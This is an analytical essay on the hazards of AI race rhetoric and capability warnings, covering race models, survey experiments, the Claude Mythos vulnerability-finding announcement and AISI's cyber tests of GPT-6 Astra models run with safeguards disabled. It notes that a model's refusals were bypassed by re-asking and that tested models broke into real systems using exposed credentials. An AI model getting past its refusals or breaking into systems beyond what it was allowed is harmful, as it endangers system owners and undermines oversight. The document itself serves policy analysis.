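In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, how much a lead improves a state's odds depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States show restraint when they discover a wide gap, and this usually outweighs the corner-cutting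 that occurs when they discover a narrow one. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Neither model tests the attention hazard. Both concern knowledge of capabilities rather than attention to the prize, and both assume that the contestants already want to win, with the value of winning fixed at 1. A warning could be represented indirectly in the 2013 model, as greater enmity or an additional team. When enmity is 1 and no capabilities are known, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

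*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), a laboratory study, suggests that what a rival does also matters. It paired 338 participants in a repeated game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main planned test found no difference in behaviour between the two higher levels, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

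In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had done so. The result in the study's title is less certain, because the effect of race position was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in another. If governments behave at all like these players, a claim that the other side is cutting corners on safety could be dangerous whether or not it is true. But the study didn't test false claims, since players saw their opponents' real moves.

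### How the public responds to race messages

The best-known experiment on such messages is now a historical one. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Their chapter on China, published online as Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes how they told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

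- one quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- one quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- one gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and cooperating with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead had little effect, which is mildly reassuring. But the Hawking article also had little effect despite its similar warning, so the Musk article's effect may be due to the messenger or to chance. Because the control group had also read that a race was beginning, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the race narrative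 itself.

No later experiment of comparable size has settled this. The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 people, about half of whom first imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. Those who imagined this gave estimates of US–China cooperation roughly 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the others did. The result is only weak evidence because the sample was small and recruited entirely from one online community.

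Recent polls show that Americans want both leadership and caution. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead to China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) comes closest to supporting the attention hazard, because it found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership. But they were no more worried about Chinese leadership, and the correlation doesn't show that learning about AI changed anyone's mind.

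### Choosing words

If race talk is risky, speakers can describe the same facts in other ways. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* recommends looking for framings that encourage collaboration and responsible progress. One possibility is to describe competition without a final winner. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, which is competitive but doesn't imply that one side must lose everything.

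Naming the specific actors involved, rather than a country, also helps. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, Sourbut (2023) criticised a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, for saying that "China" was preserving its access to chips by smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit and investing in its own industry. Different people and companies were doing these things, and Nvidia, an American company, had designed a chip to fit under the limit. Sourbut argued that lumping them together as one national actor encourages readers to think in terms of "us" and "them".

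The newsletter's staff agreed that the wording was ambiguous. They rewrote the passage to say that Nvidia had designed the chip, and cut a sentence about the two countries competing for chips. Stephen Clare, a commenter, supported the general point but thought Sourbut went too far in saying that nations weren't meaningful players in AI. He cited export controls and subsidies for Chinese chip companies that might reach $150 billion. Clare was right, and "the Chinese government" is the accurate phrase when the government is acting.

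*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it dangerous. This argument is useful to speakers who can't avoid the subject of strategic power. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it, and anyone who did control it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

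They accept that a state might race anyway. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. But if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, it would do better to wait. Unsupported claims about a Chinese AGI project could therefore do as much damage as true statements about AI's power.

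Katzke and Futerman think the situation is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even imperfect verification might be enough to make it the better choice.

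The result depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If an official has heard about the military advantage but not the dangers, winning alone may look worth 12, and then racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The argument also won't persuade people like Krishnan, who don't expect AGI soon and want to win a commercial contest.

### Warnings that prompt restraint

Fear of losing control can also give governments a selfish reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper, models a choice between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

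In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Early strategists feared that this kind of claim would make a government hurry, but Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

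This shows that a head of government can take the warning about loss of control seriously and call for restraint. But it is only a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain also has little chance of building superintelligence before the United States or China, so it gives up less by proposing restraint than either of them would by agreeing to it.

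## Claude Mythos: announcing a dangerous capability in public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos, so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not put it on general sale. Unlike warnings about a race, which were mostly about what AI might become, this warning was about a system that already existed. Both criminals and governments could act on the warning.

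Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a system, steal data or take control. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

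Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

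Anthropic expected other developers, including some who would be less careful, to reach the same level before long. Defenders needed to know that they had limited time to repair their software, so Anthropic publicised the threat while withholding the model.

Anthropic treated the flaws similarly. It gave technical details of some that developers had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash. Once a fix is out, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic held back the data hazard but accepted an idea hazard and an attention hazard, because readers still learned that the flaws existed and that a machine could find them.

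Anthropic also included part of the race narrative in the announcement, writing that the new capabilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. An official in Beijing could read this as a statement of the model's purpose, even though most of the announcement is about repairing software that Chinese companies also use.

### The leak in March

By April, Anthropic could no longer keep the model secret. Twelve days before the announcement, an error in its publishing system had exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described one of them, a draft blog post in which the company called the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. Five days later, *Anthropic mistakenly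 leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a second accidental leak.

The leak probably didn't cause the announcement, because the draft was already laid out as a web page with a publication date and included the plan to give defenders a head start. But the leak made silence a much worse option, since the public would have had an alarming draft and no explanation of what Anthropic meant to do about it. Secrecy would have been hard to maintain anyway, with more than 50 organisations using the same unannounced model to repair software.

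The leak also limits how much attention the April announcement can have added, and so does what attackers already knew. In February OpenAI had released a model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Even before the leak, Anthropic had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Attackers of that kind already knew that AI was useful. The April announcement could still have been news to less sophisticated criminals, and it included a striking claim, absent from Nolan's account of the draft, that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser.

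### Governments and rival developers

Governments and companies outside Glasswing asked for access, probably because they had heard that a few organisations had a tool for finding flaws in everyone's software. None of the launch partners was Chinese, and Chinese analysts worried about being excluded. Before the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, news reports described anxiety in Beijing about the model and said official US–China talks on AI were possible.

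This part of the Mythos case comes closest to what the early strategists feared, but it is ambiguous. Anxiety can lead a government to build its own version, to negotiate, or to do both, and a reported prospect of talks is weak evidence of restraint. The anxiety is also hard to attribute to the wording of the announcement, because a government that cannot use a tool that can find flaws in its own banks' software has reason to worry however the developer describes it.

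Official warnings followed Anthropic's announcement. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that the most advanced AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted similar concerns from the head of the G20's financial stability board and from China's top intelligence official. Each of these statements drew some attention, which makes it harder to say what the announcement added.

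Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of hacking skill, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this as part of a trend in which hacking skill emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer who had never heard of Mythos would have reached the same level too. A few weeks is also very little time to decide to copy a model and train a new one, so GPT-5.5 is evidence that other developers were already approaching this capability without the announcement's influence.

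Chinese developers were further behind. In tests published in July, AISI found that two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also trailed the best American ones.

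According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI regards this gap as the time defenders have to prepare. A developer can monitor users and block dangerous requests while a model is available only through its own service, but it cannot reliably do so once people have their own copies. In the tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but asking again was enough to get past the refusal.

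### Whether attackers followed

About a month after the announcement, a Reuters analysis concluded that the fears about Mythos were overstated. That was early to judge, since few people outside Glasswing could use the model and criminals need time to change their methods. But Martin reported that by late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

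*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while cutting their costs. It attributed this largely to easily obtained hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Security professionals originally designed these frameworks to test their own organisations' defences. Attackers reportedly used one to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

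The timing suggests that attacks rose more because the tools spread than because of the publicity. If headlines about Mythos had drawn in attackers by themselves, attacks should have started to climb in the spring. They climbed about five months later, when cheap tools were widely available. A lag of four to seven months would also put open models at Mythos's April level between early August and early November.

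That match may be a coincidence. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would reproduce the recent jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Attackers also didn't need a model as capable as Mythos. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

None of this rules out that the announcement prompted some attacks. Someone who read about Mythos in April may have waited all summer for a tool to become available, and their attacks would appear in the autumn figures.

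Publicity and access probably multiply each other's effects. Suppose 1,000 criminals might use AI to break into networks. Some share of them think of doing so, and some share can get a capable tool. If the two are independent, the number of attackers is 1,000 times the first share times the second.

| Criminals who can get a capable tool | Attackers if 10% think of using it | Attackers if publicity raises this to 30% |
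| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 |

On these invented numbers, publicity adds 10 attackers while the tool is scarce and 100 once it is common. Withholding the tool therefore limits the harm of announcing it, but only while comparable tools stay scarce. But criminals also learn from one another. If 30% of them would have thought of using AI by the autumn anyway, the April publicity added nothing to the autumn total.

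Glasswing's partners could have repaired their software without any publicity, so a record number of patches isn't in itself evidence that the public warning helped. Publicity matters more for the far larger number of organisations that have to install the patches, and for persuading their managers to pay for the work.

Some of the year's intrusions involved no criminals. In September Martin reported that models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic had got into real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are evidence about the models and the people testing them, but not about whether the announcement tempted anyone.

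### Was the warning marketing?

Critics said Anthropic's warning was marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous for general sale also tells customers how good it is. Anthropic had already set the price Glasswing's participants would pay once their free credits ran out. The files that leaked in March included plans for an invitation-only retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

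The warning could be true even though Anthropic clearly had something to gain. Software developer Simon Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) sided with the company on the day of the announcement. By limiting access, Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time. In October, Anthropic widened access to its strongest models for security professionals who passed its checks.

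Independent tests are better evidence of what Mythos Preview can do than anyone's opinion of Anthropic's motives. AISI ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This was a real advance, although the simulated network was small and weakly defended.

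Anthropic spoke publicly about Claude Mythos mainly because it expected competitors to catch up soon. GPT-5.5 ended its lead within weeks, which supports the warning but weakens any boast about being ahead.

Anthropic's motives make little difference to the attention hazard, because a criminal can learn as much from an advertisement as from a sincere warning. They matter more to the warning's benefits. A hospital manager who takes the warning for a sales pitch may ignore it, while an attacker who suspects the same can test the claim with little effort.

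### Al-Qaida's message and the question of what counts as new

No comparable document shows what any cybercriminal thought of the Mythos announcement. Al-Zawahiri's 1999 message is unusual evidence because he wrote in it that the enemy's repeated concern had drawn al-Qaida's attention to biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center traces the message to two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul. The seller claimed they had been stolen from the office of al-Qaida's military chief. A photograph of William Cohen with his bag of sugar was also allegedly found in Afghanistan, which would support the theory that his television appearance was one of the warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind.

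A shortage of expertise held al-Qaida back. Al-Zawahiri wrote in the same message that looking for a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. He dismissed the first specialist in 2000, and the replacement had only a bachelor's degree. The group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led intervention in Afghanistan began in October 2001.

The comparison with Mythos is only partly reassuring. Al-Qaida was interested but lacked expertise, which a capable model supplies. As long as developers keep such models away from attackers, a criminal who becomes interested in hacking faces some of the same difficulty. Much of that difficulty disappears once a comparable model is cheap and easy to download.

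The message is also relevant to how speakers should judge whether a fact is already too well known to be dangerous. Al-Zawahiri noted that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, and he drew on published books and articles in leading scientific journals. An expert in 1997 would have said that Cohen was giving nothing away, but what Cohen said may well have been news to al-Qaida's leaders.

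Under one proposed test, a speaker should therefore ask whether a statement would be news to someone who wants to do harm and has read very little, and give less weight to whether it would surprise a specialist. By this standard, the Mythos announcement contained a lot of new information. A small-time fraudster may not have known that AI could help find flaws, though a state hacking group did.

The test is too strict on its own, because almost any fact is new to somebody. It should also account for what the poorly informed person could do with the news. The fraudster could not get Mythos in April 2026, so probably could not do much with the news then. By November, illegal resellers and free frameworks had changed that.

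The test also leaves out poorly informed defenders. A town council that has never heard of AI-assisted hacking learns as much from a public warning as the fraudster does, and may have more to gain. If the NCSC is right that basic precautions would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen, the least informed organisations need warnings most. A speaker who withheld everything that might be news to an ignorant criminal would also withhold it from these organisations.

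### The UK institute's report of December 2026

AISI, a government body, made a similar choice to Anthropic's on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. In April, Mythos had been the first model to get through AISI's small, weakly defended network.

The institute had spent five months building the new network, Zero Energy, with a security firm, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main results:

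| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote on X that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

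The results have important limits. The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the tests don't measure what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

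AISI doesn't sell models, so the charge of marketing is much weaker against it than against Anthropic. It was also adding to what the developer had already made public about the danger. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave Astra that rating at launch, about two weeks before AISI published.

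AISI's report independently confirmed the rating and gave defenders a date by which to take it seriously. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The most hazardous detail in the results may be that a break-in cost $168. That figure gives criminals a new reason to look for a model without safeguards, but it may also persuade a company's board to pay for better security.
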